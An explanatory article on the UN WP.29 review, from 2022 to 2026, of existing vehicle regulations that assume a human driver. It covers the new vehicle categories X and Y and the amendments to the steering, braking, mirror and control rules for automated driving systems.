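# The UN review of existing vehicle regulations for driverless vehicles

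## Why did existing vehicle rules need a review, and who carried it out?

In 2022 the UN began reviewing the international technical rules for cars, vans, trucks and buses to find and amend those that a vehicle without a human driver could not meet. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body in Geneva, ordered the review. Experts from its six working parties carried it out, and a task force under France and China coordinated them. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted amendments to roughly 90 regulations, together with the first global rules on automated driving itself, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

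The older rules needed a review because many of them assume a vehicle has a driver. They require a control within the driver's reach or a warning lamp in the driver's view. A driverless vehicle fails such a rule however safely it moves, because nobody is there to use the control or see the lamp.

Steering is the clearest example. *Regulation No 79* (2008), an older version of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) steering rules, allowed electronic steering aids on the understanding that the driver could override them "at all times". It did not permit general approval of what it called autonomous steering systems, which follow signals from outside the vehicle and need no driver on board, citing concerns about who had primary responsibility for controlling such a vehicle and the lack of an international protocol for sending it steering commands.

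Other regulations cover what the driver can see, so they have nothing to regulate in a vehicle without a driver. Australia's Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities reprinted one of them in full, *UN Regulation No. 125* (2018), which covers the driver's forward field of vision. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 166* (2026) covers "the driver's awareness of vulnerable road users" close to the front and sides of the vehicle.

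Some rules refer to the driver only to set a point for measurements. Crash tests and windscreen requirements use the R-point, a reference point for a particular seat. In its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022), the European Commission had to set aside one windscreen provision because a vehicle without a driver's seat has no driver's R-point to measure from.

### How the UN makes vehicle rules

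WP.29 meets three times a year and works under two treaties, described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Under the 1958 Agreement, it adopts UN Regulations by a qualified majority of the parties present and voting. A new text enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months, and countries that apply a Regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. Under the 1998 Agreement, WP.29 adopts global technical regulations (GTRs) by consensus. Each party then incorporates the GTR into its own law, but there is no mutual recognition of approvals.

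The two treaties suit different ways of certifying a vehicle. In type approval, an authority certifies a vehicle type before sale. Under the steering regulation, for example, the manufacturer submits a description of the system and a representative vehicle for a technical service to test. If the vehicle passes, the authority issues an approval number and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. Every vehicle of that type then carries a circular mark containing the letter E and the approving country's number. Under self-certification, the American method, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies.

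A requirement written around a driver is an obstacle whether an authority certifies compliance or the manufacturer declares it, since neither can honestly do so for a driverless vehicle. The European Union's representative made this point when WP.29 discussed the first results in June 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report on the fitness of UN Regulations and UN Global Technical Regulations* (2023), a page on a website that collects UN vehicle rule-making papers and session reports.

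Six subsidiary working parties draft the regulations, and a driverless shuttle involves the work of all six. GRVA handles automated and connected vehicles, as well as braking and steering. GRSG handles general safety, including glazing and bus construction. GRSP covers crash protection, GRE covers lighting, GRPE covers pollution and energy, and GRBP covers noise and tyres.

### Why a rule for the driving system was not enough

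An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) ties that definition to an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed to work in, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time, including steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It doesn't include deciding where to go. Some parts of the task happen within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and others over seconds, such as choosing a lane.

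The new UN Regulation on ADS covers only how well a vehicle drives. It provides for the approval of vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel GTR requires the manufacturer to document a safety case that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task. A manufacturer could do all this and still have no approval for the brakes, lamps, seats or glass, because authorities approve each of those under a separate regulation. The European Commission acknowledged in the recitals to its own 2022 ADS rules that requirements for the rest of the vehicle had to complement approval of the driving system.

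### The European Union's 2022 rules

The Commission wrote those further requirements the same summer, and they were in force before the UN groups reported on their screening. Its ADS regulation covered vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, run on a predefined route between fixed end points, or park themselves in a predefined parking facility. The companion act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022), dealt with everything else on the vehicle.

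Its annexes cover the existing requirements item by item for three types of vehicle: goods vehicles with no driver's seat or occupants, vehicles that carry occupants but have no driver's seat, and dual-mode vehicles. A dual-mode vehicle can be driven by either a person or the ADS. Under the EU's 2022 rules, it could switch between the two only at a standstill. In manual mode, the ordinary requirements apply.

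Some requirements, such as those on fuel tanks, apply unchanged to a vehicle without a driver's seat. Others no longer apply because the automated driving system (ADS) takes over the function they cover. For many of the rest, the Commission stated that approval was "not possible under the regulatory act", which did not yet have specific requirements for fully automated vehicles, and it wrote substitute requirements.

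| Subject | EU treatment of a vehicle without a driver's seat (2022) |
|---|---|
| Steering | Basic mechanical requirements stay; limits on the force needed at the steering control go; failure messages go to the ADS and to any remote operator |
| Braking | Another energy supply replaces the driver's muscular force; where the UN rule requires more than one control, the vehicle needs two independent power sources |
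| Mirrors and other indirect vision | No requirement, since the ADS covers the function |
| Marking of controls and warning lamps | No requirement |
| Safety-belt reminder | Any seat in the first row counts as a front passenger seat; the signal goes to the ADS and to any remote operator |
| Glazing | If the vehicle carries occupants, any forward-facing outer glass at the front counts as the windscreen |
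| Lights | Requirements stay; the ADS switches the lights and receives the fault messages |
| Frontal crash tests | If the vehicle carries occupants, the foremost passenger's R-point replaces the driver's; vehicles below 30 km/h are exempt |

Most of these substitutes send the ADS what used to go to the driver. Braking was more difficult because a conventional car still has a person who can press harder on the pedal if brake assistance fails. The European Commission left a note in the middle of the legal text: "Issue of failure to be covered (no driver as fallback)". It offered no substitute in the case of dangerous goods, and no fully automated vehicle intended to carry them could obtain approval.

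The scheme was also small, applying only while registrations of a vehicle type stayed within 1,500 a year across the Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). This still allowed some production of buses and goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, for which the small-series limit had been zero, but it was too few for a carmaker planning mass production. The Commission had committed to adopting requirements for unlimited series by July 2024, but it began to lift the cap only in March 2026, and only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. One reason was that new UN requirements on the steering and braking of dual-mode vehicles now let such cars comply with the ordinary EU framework. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added valet parking to the list for vehicles in unlimited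 series.

The delay arose because EU type approval is based largely on UN Regulations. The EU could make exceptions for a few thousand vehicles on its own, but mass production, and recognition of the approvals outside the EU, depended on changing those regulations.

### The mandate of March 2022

Experts in Geneva had noticed the problem by 2020. That year, Germany's expert pointed GRSG to a list of regulations the group would have to reconsider because of the definition of "driver", according to GlobalAutoRegs. At the same meeting, Finland and OICA, the international association of carmakers, suggested that vehicles such as autonomous shuttles might need new categories.

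WP.29 mandated the review at its session of 7 to 11 March 2022, according to the session report reprinted on GlobalAutoRegs' page *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). OICA advised reviewing whether the UN Regulations and GTRs were fit for ADS, including driverless systems, because the texts might refer to drivers. GRVA's chair replied that the committee that coordinates WP.29's work had discussed the same need and was preparing a common approach. The European Commission supported the idea. The United States advised working in phases, first identifying the relevant regulations and then evaluating the provisions and tests in them that might depend on a driver. WP.29 asked all its working parties to screen their rules by March 2023.

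OICA had a commercial interest in getting rules quickly. Two months later its expert told GRVA that automated driving systems were close to market, that legal uncertainty would delay them, and that separate national schemes might diverge. He asked for a global certification scheme by the end of 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Vision of an ADS road map and related future activities at UNECE/GRVA* (2022). Canada's expert asked whether only a few members from one region wanted this, and was told that all 37 members backed it. Governments were less enthusiastic when the proposal reached WP.29 in June. The American representative warned that the safety guidelines then in preparation would not be mature enough to turn into law. Canada shared the concern, and the Netherlands preferred to learn more from trials first.

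The carmakers missed their date by about half a year. The dispute over how safe an automated driver has to be did not affect the screening, probably because the screening did not depend on the answer. A reviewer can tell that a braking rule assumes a foot on a pedal without agreeing with anyone on the required level of safety.

### FADS and its sister groups

France volunteered in May 2022 to lead the screening, and China offered to contribute actively. The two later co-chaired FADS, a GRVA task force on whether existing regulations were fit for ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on the Fitness of GRVA Regulations*, FADS was responsible for reviewing GRVA's own regulations and coordinating the screening in the other working parties.

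The groups needed common instructions for the screening. GRVA endorsed a guidance document in September 2022, after comments from six countries and OICA, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Screening of UN Regulations and GTRs* (2022). GRVA also confirmed that the screening would exclude the automated lane keeping system (ALKS), the subject of UN Regulation No. 157, which WP.29 had adopted in June 2020. A car with ALKS still has a steering wheel, pedals and a driver who must take over when prompted, so rules written for a driver can still be applied.

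In September 2023, FADS proposed starting with amendments to the braking and steering regulations for dual-mode vehicles, which also have a steering wheel and pedals. Japan's representative asked why, given that ALKS had required no such change, but GRVA accepted the priority.

The other working parties set up their own groups. Most were called AVRS, short for automated vehicles regulatory screening, but the lighting experts in GRE called theirs AVSR. GlobalAutoRegs' *Taskforce on the Fitness of GRVA Regulations and GTRs for ADS* (2022) reports that when GRVA reviewed progress in September 2022, the Netherlands reported for GRSG and Germany for GRSP. Document lists on GlobalAutoRegs show that the groups in GRSP and GRBP were preparing their first meetings that December.

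GRPE was the last group to start its screening. When the French co-chair of FADS asked it for a task force in January 2023, OICA agreed but asked whether combustion engines would still exist in the future and whether laboratories would still test automated vehicles on rollers. GRPE's chair invited the new group to hold its first meeting around the April session, a month after the date WP.29 had set for the end of the screening. The report therefore went to WP.29 in June 2023 before GRPE's results were complete.

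The chairs of the task forces coordinated the work, and in June 2023 WP.29 decided to keep this arrangement for the next stage, drafting amendments. Representatives of the groups planned to meet in Paris from 16 to 20 October 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report on the fitness of WP.29 Regulations and Global Technical Regulations* (2023). The papers listed on GlobalAutoRegs for this first joint session included a comparison of the terms and definitions the groups had been using and a French paper on subcategories for automated vehicles. Joint sessions became frequent once drafting was well under way. GlobalAutoRegs lists an agenda for the third session from February 2025 and one for the ninth from November 2025. GRPE's task force, which had started late, agreed to wind up at its 35th meeting on 12 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

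## What did the screening look for, and what did it find?

GRVA's secretary drafted the common guidance using comments from governments and industry, and the other working parties followed it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when the American representative in GRPE asked in January 2023 what volunteers would have to do, the secretary pointed to this guidance, document GRVA-14-54/Rev.1.

FADS drew up a list of words for reviewers to look for in each regulation, and GRPE's group took it over in April 2023, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Relevant terms for screening regulations for applicability to ADS vehicles* (2023) shows. A rule that assumes a driver usually mentions one, so a word search should catch most cases, but it can miss an assumption in the definition of a technical term. For example, a vehicle's "mass in running order" conventionally includes 75 kg for the driver, and Russia later proposed changing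 the definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The screening then had to establish whether each regulation was relevant to vehicles with an ADS, if so, whether it was ready for them as it stood, and if not, how large a change it needed.

Governments and industry divided the regulations between them for review. In GRSG, the Netherlands reviewed at least eight, Japan five, Germany four and China three, according to the papers that GlobalAutoRegs lists for 2023. The United States reviewed the glazing regulation and its global counterpart. OICA and CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, reviewed many of the others, including those on gas-fuelled vehicles and theft protection. Both associations also co-wrote the GRVA version of the final report with six governments. The associations knew the test procedures well, but they had a commercial stake in the outcome.

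### The reports of 2023 and 2024

WP.29 adopted the report on the screening in June 2023, as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2023/86. The clearest count comes from GRBP, the working party for noise and tyres. By February 2023 its group had preliminarily checked 21 regulations and marked 13 for further consideration, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of Special Interest Group on Automated Vehicle Regulation Screening (SIG AVRS)* (2023). Three years later GRBP had proposals to amend seven regulations.

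GRVA's list grew instead. By 2026 the working party had amended or was amending 13 of its regulations, including the one on automated lane keeping, which the screening had originally left out, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA*. Even a regulation that works well with a driver may need a provision for when an ADS feature is driving the same car.

GRSG's priorities were the regulations on glazing, buses and event data recorders, and R.E.3 and S.R.1, the two resolutions that define vehicle categories. The experts regarded all these findings as provisional. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they warned in the GRVA version of the report that their recommendations "may evolve significantly" once drafting began.

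In March 2024, France presented WP.29 with revised results, priorities and a proposed timetable for the amendments (WP.29-192-18). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Union's representative urged the working parties to speed up so that the amendments would keep pace with the new rules on the ADS itself.

The 2023 report was most useful for identifying problems that affected many regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France's representative listed four of them for WP.29. There were no vehicle categories for driverless vehicles. Nobody had settled how a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) should affect the requirements and tests. Test laboratories needed a way to run tests on an automated vehicle. Some questions were matters of policy, such as whether driverless vehicles may carry dangerous goods and what an ADS should do when a passenger unfastens a seat belt.

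### Categories X and Y

Each UN Regulation applies to certain categories of vehicle. Under R.E.3, category M covers passenger vehicles, N covers goods vehicles, and L covers mopeds, motorcycles, three-wheelers and light four-wheelers called quadricycles. None of these categories distinguishes a shuttle with no driver's seat from an ordinary minibus. Without a separate category for such shuttles, each regulation would need its own definition of them before it could exempt them from any requirement.

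In October 2022 the expert from OICA, an industry group, asked GRSG for legal certainty on whether to create new vehicle categories or deal with each use in the individual regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory activities related to Automated Driving* (2022). In July 2023 OICA and CLEPA, another industry group, submitted a detailed proposal for subcategories in R.E.3. Several delegations in GRVA welcomed it but thought it had too many subcategories. They also pointed out that categories matter to administrations outside WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for new vehicle subcategories for vehicles equipped with automated driving systems* (2023).

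WP.29 set up a task force on AV categories in November 2023, after the screening groups jointly asked for one. China, the European Union, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported it, and Germany and the United Kingdom offered to chair it. GRVA's chair asked for the categories to be as simple as possible, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a task force on AV categories* (2023).

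The motorcycle makers' association, IMMA, wanted category L left out for the time being. It argued that the category was too diverse, that two-wheelers were very hard to automate and that there was no urgency. Germany and the United Kingdom refused to exclude it in advance. The disagreement continued in September 2024, when Germany's representative pointed out that category L includes four-wheelers. France's added that WP.29 should not neglect the small quadricycle makers, who had no representative in the room, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ACV task force status report to GRVA* (2024). IMMA's objection is reasonable for motorcycles, but a small four-wheeled delivery robot may well be closer to a quadricycle than to a van. The drafts of October 2024 still covered all of category L, and IMMA declined to support them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2024).

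By then the task force had reduced the industry's long list to two categories. Category Y is for vehicles with an ADS and no provision for occupants, such as a delivery pod, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R94*. Category X is for driverless vehicles that carry people. Finland's transport agency proposed a category D for dual-mode vehicles, but the proposal was dropped.

Staff may still have to move a "driverless" vehicle manually, for example to shunt a shuttle around a depot or get it out of the way after a breakdown. The task force proposed a threshold of 6 km/h, about walking pace, for manual driving, and GRVA debated it in September 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later amendment on mirrors and cameras deals with vehicles of categories X and Y separately from ADS vehicles that have a manual mode above 6 km/h. This suggests that a vehicle a person can drive only at walking pace remains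 in category X or Y, while one with a faster manual mode counts as an ordinary vehicle with an ADS. The amendment also allows for category X vehicles that somebody on board can operate without a driver's seat.

The new categories supplement the old ones, so the rules still have to decide whether a vehicle is mainly for people or for goods. S.R.1 uses a formula for this:

P − (M + 68N) > 68N

P is the maximum permitted laden mass in kilograms, M is the mass in running order, and N is the number of seats excluding the driver's. The left side is the mass that remains for goods when every seat is full, and the right side is the mass of the passengers, counted as 68 kg each. A van with a maximum mass of 3,000 kg, a running mass of 2,000 kg and two passenger seats has 864 kg left for goods and 136 kg of passengers, so it meets the formula's condition for a goods vehicle. A car with a maximum mass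 of 2,000 kg, a running mass of 1,500 kg and four passenger seats has 228 kg left for goods and 272 kg of passengers, so it does not.

An ordinary goods vehicle may have up to six seats besides the driver's, but one in category X may have seven, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The extra seat probably replaces the driver's, since both vehicles then hold seven people. Category X can therefore include goods vehicles, such as an automated van with a few seats, as well as passenger vehicles.

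GRSG adopted the text for R.E.3 in April 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVC* (2025), the text included a definition of a bidirectional vehicle, which can travel with either end in front, although the European Commission's expert objected that the task force itself had thought the definition premature. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) records that WP.29 unanimously adopted Revision 8 of R.E.3 in November 2025.

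The matching change to S.R.1, which serves the 1998 Agreement, passed by consensus on 12 November 2025. The United States and San Marino abstained. Canada's position is unclear, because the session record reprinted by GlobalAutoRegs lists it both as in favour and as abstaining, but an abstention would not have blocked the consensus. The American abstention is more significant, because the United States is the main country that relies on self-certification and had supported the work on categories two years earlier.

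### ADS features of type 1 and type 2

Categories X and Y leave out a large group of cars, those that have a steering wheel and pedals but can also drive themselves. The 2022 guidance had called them "dual mode", but no group had agreed on a definition. In September 2023 the International Telecommunication Union's representative told GRVA that the term meant vehicles in which control can pass between the person and the system. France's representative said it also covered cars with automated valet parking. Canada and the United States advised against using the term too freely.

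The two explanations describe different situations. On a motorway, the person at the wheel may be reading while the ADS drives, but is still there to take over. In a car park, the owner has got out and the car is empty. A dashboard warning lamp can help only in the first situation, even if both cars are the same model.

In May 2025 France proposed using "ADS feature types 1 and 2" in the existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and many of the amendments adopted the distinction. Their use of it suggests that a type 1 feature relies on a person who can take over the driving and a type 2 feature does not. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment on door latches sets requirements for door-closure warnings and locks in vehicles with a type 2 feature, and an amendment on theft protection waives certain requirements for vehicles of categories X and Y, for remote-controlled parking, and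 for vehicles with an active type 2 feature and an authorised digital key. Both amendments treat a car with a type 2 feature much like a vehicle that never has a driver.

The regulations needed both sets of terms because a vehicle's category is permanent, while a feature can be on or off. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRSP's drafters therefore followed the principle that no special provisions apply when a person is driving an ADS vehicle outside category X, but the requirements for ADS vehicles apply when an ADS feature is active.

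### Tests for a vehicle that nobody can drive

Many regulations specify a test at a certain speed. A shuttle whose ODD limits it to a business park at 25 km/h may never reach that speed, and the 2023 report raised the question of how to handle such cases. In May 2023, the United Kingdom had proposed a concept for applying the existing requirements according to the ODD. The British research company TRL developed one version for Britain's approval scheme. TRL's *Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements overview report* divides low-speed automated passenger vehicles into two levels of crashworthiness, one for a standard ODD and one for an ODD with reduced risk.

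This would avoid requiring a heavy crash structure on a slow shuttle that may not need one. But a manufacturer can widen the ODD after the sale with a software update, and it cannot strengthen the body of a shuttle that is already on the road. Other traffic may also hit a slow vehicle at high speed. WP.29 distinguished categories X and Y by whether the vehicle carries people, not by its ODD.

A vehicle without pedals poses a more basic problem for laboratories. A noise test requires accelerating past a microphone, and a brake test requires stopping hard from a set speed on an empty track. An ADS is designed to drive sensibly, so it would not normally do either. The 2023 report therefore called for a test mode, a setting in which testers can make the vehicle perform the required manoeuvre.

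Changes were drafted separately for each regulation. During 2025, GRBP's group drafted special provisions for testing ADS vehicles under several of its regulations. The amendment on run-flat tyres adds an annex of such provisions and defines a "Vehicle Master Control Switch", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The switch appears to replace the ignition, which a driverless vehicle may not have in any familiar form. An amendment on electromagnetic compatibility defines test configurations for an ADS and changes the test conditions for vehicles with active ADS features. Drafting separately caused problems, and a 2026 review of seven GRBP proposals found that the special testing provisions in three of them were unclear.

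### Duties other than driving

Drivers also have duties other than driving, such as checking that a bus's doors are shut or that children in a car are wearing their belts. These duties fall outside the dynamic driving task, so a rule on how well an ADS drives does not cover them. But the older regulations often rely on drivers to perform them. For example, a belt reminder only gets a passenger to buckle up if somebody responds to it.

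France raised the issue at WP.29 in November 2024, and the screening groups spent much of the following spring on it. France supplied a list of such tasks in February 2025, and the European Commission proposed high-level requirements for them. GRPE's group searched the pollution rules for similar duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the groups had a consolidated list by May, and CLEPA and OICA commented on it.

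Part of the difficulty was deciding who should take over each duty. The ADS can keep the vehicle at a standstill until the doors are shut, but it can't fasten a passenger's belt, so someone has to decide whether it should wait, stop or remind the passenger again. A June 2025 paper on the difference between a "user" and an "operator" suggests that the groups were also still working out the roles of the people involved. The drafters eventually wrote many of the answers into the individual regulations, as with the door warnings and locks for type 2 features.

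Warnings were a related problem because a conventional regulation requires a lamp that the driver can see. For driverless vehicles, the amendments distinguish an optical signal, which a person sees, from a logical signal, which the vehicle sends to the ADS as data. The ADS can then slow down or stop when, for example, a tyre loses pressure. In a car that switches between a human driver and an ADS, the regulation also has to specify when one signal replaces the other. The 2026 review found that the run-flat tyre proposal had not made this clear.

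Passengers may also need some of the information. A shuttle passenger can do nothing about a brake fault but may want to know why the vehicle has stopped. France put three questions to WP.29 in November 2024, including one about communication with ADS users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

### Amend the old rules or write new ones

France also asked whether WP.29 should keep amending each regulation or develop two new ones for automated vehicles, one on crashworthiness and one on general safety. Some delegations gave initial views. WP.29 sent the report to its group on ADS, which was to meet in Seoul that December. It also allowed for a special FADS session, open to everyone, in early 2025.

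New regulations for driverless vehicles would have repeated much of the old ones, because most of the old requirements have nothing to do with the driver. A door latch, for example, has to hold in a crash whoever is driving. WP.29 would have had to make later changes twice, and dual-mode cars would have had to satisfy the old rules in one mode and the new ones in the other. There was still a good case for starting afresh. Drafters could have begun with a vehicle that has no driver, instead of adding exceptions to dozens of texts that assume one, and a shuttle maker could have found the main requirements in two documents.

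WP.29 chose to amend the existing regulations, which led to the roughly 90 amendments of June 2026. UN News (2026) quotes UNECE as saying that this would ensure "continuity of the regulatory framework while enabling innovative vehicle designs".

The drawback was inconsistency between the draft amendments. Shortly before the vote, the United Kingdom compared the wording across 19 regulations and recommended removing duplicate definitions of basic terms, including ADS. It also asked how some requirements should apply to category Y, and whether they should apply only while an ADS feature was active. FADS then produced a single document correcting 60 of the draft amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

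## How were the rules on steering, brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection rewritten?

The drafters dropped requirements that made sense only with a driver, redirected the driver's warnings to the ADS, and kept the old rules for when a person drives. The steering regulation shows how long this took and how much of the old text had nothing to do with the driver.

### Steering

UN Regulation No. 79 entered into force on 1 December 1988, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 79*, and 51 parties to the 1958 Agreement applied it by March 2026. It classifies steering systems by whether the force to turn the wheels comes from the driver's muscles, the driver with power assistance, or an energy supply alone. Testers also measure how much effort steering takes after a failure. In January 2026, Korea's expert asked GRVA to clarify the conditions for that test.

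Part of Australia's steering rule, which uses terms from No. 79, depends on a driver. The Australian Government (2018) requires vehicles with full power steering to be able to give a visual warning of a steering failure "to the driver". It also requires that the failure of a non-mechanical part not prevent effective steering. A consultation draft from the Australian Government limits the turning circle to a radius of 12 metres for cars and 12.5 metres for heavy trucks and buses. Of these requirements, only the warning needs a driver, because a driverless shuttle must still be able to steer after a fault and turn corners.

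### Japan's question about lane keeping

In September 2023 Japan's representative asked GRVA why dual-mode vehicles needed changes to the steering regulation and the two braking regulations, Nos. 13 and 13-H, when ALKS had not. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS* (2023) contains several replies, but none compares dual-mode vehicles with ALKS. The American representative said that the task force had spent its first phase identifying obstacles and would spend the second removing them. He added that FRAV, the group working on functional requirements for automated vehicles, had not defined "dual mode".

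Much of the remaining discussion was about that term. GRVA then asked FADS to focus on vehicles with both an ADS and normal equipment for manual driving, which kept the same priority without using the term.

The later drafts suggest that lane keeping had fitted into the old rules partly because they exempted it. In 2025 FADS proposed removing the exemptions for ALKS from the steering regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a similar proposal for No. 13. Exempting one function was tolerable with a driver in the seat, but exempting every ADS would have left authorities with little to check in the steering of a vehicle that nobody can take over.

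### From the first steering draft to the new series

A draft for steering, GRVA/2024/10, was already under revision in January 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists consolidated changes to it from that month, along with a question-and-answer paper on adapting all three regulations. China submitted its views on the open questions.

Work on No. 79 became much busier the following year, when governments, industry and the working groups produced 46 documents on it. The United Kingdom wrote about warnings and the European Commission about tests. Carmakers and parts suppliers, through OICA and CLEPA, wrote about steer-by-wire, in which electronics carry the steering command instead of a mechanical link. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records that WP.29 adopted a separate supplement clarifying the rules for such systems, with all 35 parties present in favour. A vehicle without a steering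 wheel needs a way to turn its wheels electronically, though the supplement was not specifically about driverless vehicles.

By June 2025 the FADS draft had four main elements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It set minimum requirements for manual control of driverless vehicles in categories X and Y, which staff may still have to move manually. It also covered remote control, added requirements for the steering equipment that an ADS uses, and removed the ALKS exemptions.

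GRVA was not ready to adopt this version and kept it on the agenda for September. FADS issued a new draft in July. In November CLEPA and OICA submitted their own amendments, which GRVA adopted with changes in January 2026. The final steering text is therefore based on a paper from the industry that has to comply with it, although the governments in GRVA decided the final wording.

The records are unclear about when WP.29 adopted the result, the 05 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs labels the first version as adopted in March 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) had committed the EU to vote for it that month. The secretariat's note in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights of interest to GRVA from the March 2026 WP.29 session* (2026) reports that all of GRVA's proposals passed. But the voting record covers only two smaller steering supplements, each with 34 votes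 in favour and none against.

The June date is more convincing because GRVA asked the secretariat in January to revise the 05 series for a June vote, and the revised version is among the June proposals in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The committee that votes on UN Regulations then adopted the full set of ADS amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

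### What the new steering rules change

The 05 series allows authorities to approve the steering of ADS vehicles, including those without manual controls. It also contains changes that have little to do with driverless vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the December 2025 version let a driver parking a car by remote control slow or stop it sooner than the system would have. That version also set transition dates for stricter requirements that earlier supplements had introduced, which helps explain why steering needed a new series.

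GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) gives the dates in the revised text:

| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| Entry into force | Countries applying No. 79 may not refuse approvals under the 05 series |
| 1 September 2027 | They need not accept approvals under older series first issued after this date |
| 1 September 2029 | They need not accept any approvals under older series |
| 1 September 2030 | Authorities may no longer approve ALKS vehicles that fail to meet paragraph 5.8 |

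A manufacturer that obtained an approval under the 04 series in 2026 can therefore count on other countries accepting it until September 2029. ALKS vehicles have a year longer to meet paragraph 5.8, one of the parts the revision expands most. They will eventually have to meet some of the new steering rules, although Japan was right that they had not needed them before.

The old limits on steering effort protect a driver who must control a car after its power assistance fails. A vehicle without a steering wheel doesn't need those limits, provided it can still steer itself after a fault. The requirements for ADS steering equipment are presumably meant to ensure that it can. They matter more than the exemptions because a passenger in a shuttle cannot correct failed steering.

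GRVA has adopted a further draft amendment on remote-control parking, which would become part of Supplement 2 to the 05 series if WP.29 approves it in March 2027. The experts discussed whether the person parking the car has to be able to see it. Japan asked for continued collection of accident data and evidence on how users' behaviour changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Mirrors, pedals and warning lamps

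The other regulations covered here changed by supplement, which adjusts an existing series without replacing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R46* (2024) reports that WP.29 had already used a supplement in November 2024 to resolve a conflict between No. 46, on mirrors and cameras, and requirements for ADS vehicles. The June 2026 amendment goes much further by lifting No. 46's requirements for indirect vision while an ADS feature is active, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

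No. 46 is written for a driver who needs to see behind and beside the vehicle. An ADS needs the same information but gets it from its own sensors, so a mirror adds nothing. The new regulation on the ADS takes over this safety purpose from No. 46. A delivery pod can do without mirrors, but a car that a person also drives has to keep them. The exemption therefore probably matters most for cars with cameras and screens instead of mirrors, since the screens could be off while the ADS is driving.

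That could cause trouble at a handover. A person taking over on a motorway needs to see the next lane at once, before pulling out, and a screen that starts only after the ADS has switched off would come on too late. The exemption is safe in such a car only if the rules on handing over control also cover when the screen must start.

The ordinary rules on mirrors don't suit category X vehicles that someone on board operates without a driver's seat, because an operator standing in a shuttle has no fixed position from which to check the view. The amendment permits alternative requirements for these vehicles and defines a "Safety Concept", which the manufacturer may have to use to explain how the operator will see enough, instead of fitting standard mirrors. GRSG was still replacing the text in April 2026, two months before the vote.

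Pedals are a simpler case. Regulation No. 35 covers the arrangement of foot controls, so that drivers who change cars find the brake in its usual place. It has no purpose in a vehicle without pedals. One GRSG draft exempts vehicles of categories X and Y from provisions on manual driving controls, but exempts other ADS vehicles only if the rules on their safety provide for it. This division is right for pedals, because someone who drives a car only occasionally needs a familiar layout at least as much as someone who drives it every day. The wording took longer to settle than the principle, and in June 2026 the United Kingdom was still proposing improvements to the text on which passenger cars the foot-control rules apply to.

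No. 121 covers the location and identification of hand controls, warning lamps and indicators. GRSG considered the first drafts for this regulation and for pedals and mirrors in April 2025 and asked for formal proposals by October. A January 2026 draft exempted category Y from all of No. 121, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R121* (2026). The proposal for the June vote adds introductory paragraphs and changes the scope to deal with categories X and Y, and with ADS vehicles that have a manual mode above 6 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN 121* (2026) shows.

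The January exemption was narrower than the one in the EU's 2022 rules, which dropped the marking requirement for any fully automated vehicle without a driver's seat. A delivery pod carries nobody who could read a symbol, but a shuttle may have controls that passengers or staff use. The narrower version makes sense because an unmarked switch is a hazard even if its user isn't driving.

### Brakes and lights

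The braking regulations, No. 13 for heavy vehicles and No. 13-H for cars and light vans, are written for a driver who presses a pedal and notices warning lamps. FADS's 2025 drafts relaxed the requirements for manual control in categories X and Y and clarified how the braking system sends its warnings to the ADS. They also covered compatibility with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. GRVA deferred the first drafts in June 2025, as it had done for steering, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2025) shows a new version for heavy vehicles in July 2025.

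Both texts were on the agenda for March 2026, but the entry for No. 13-H carried a note that WP.29 would consider it in June with the new ADS regulations. GRVA revised both texts before the June vote. The timing was sensible because approving the brakes of a car without pedals is of little use without a way to approve the system that operates them.

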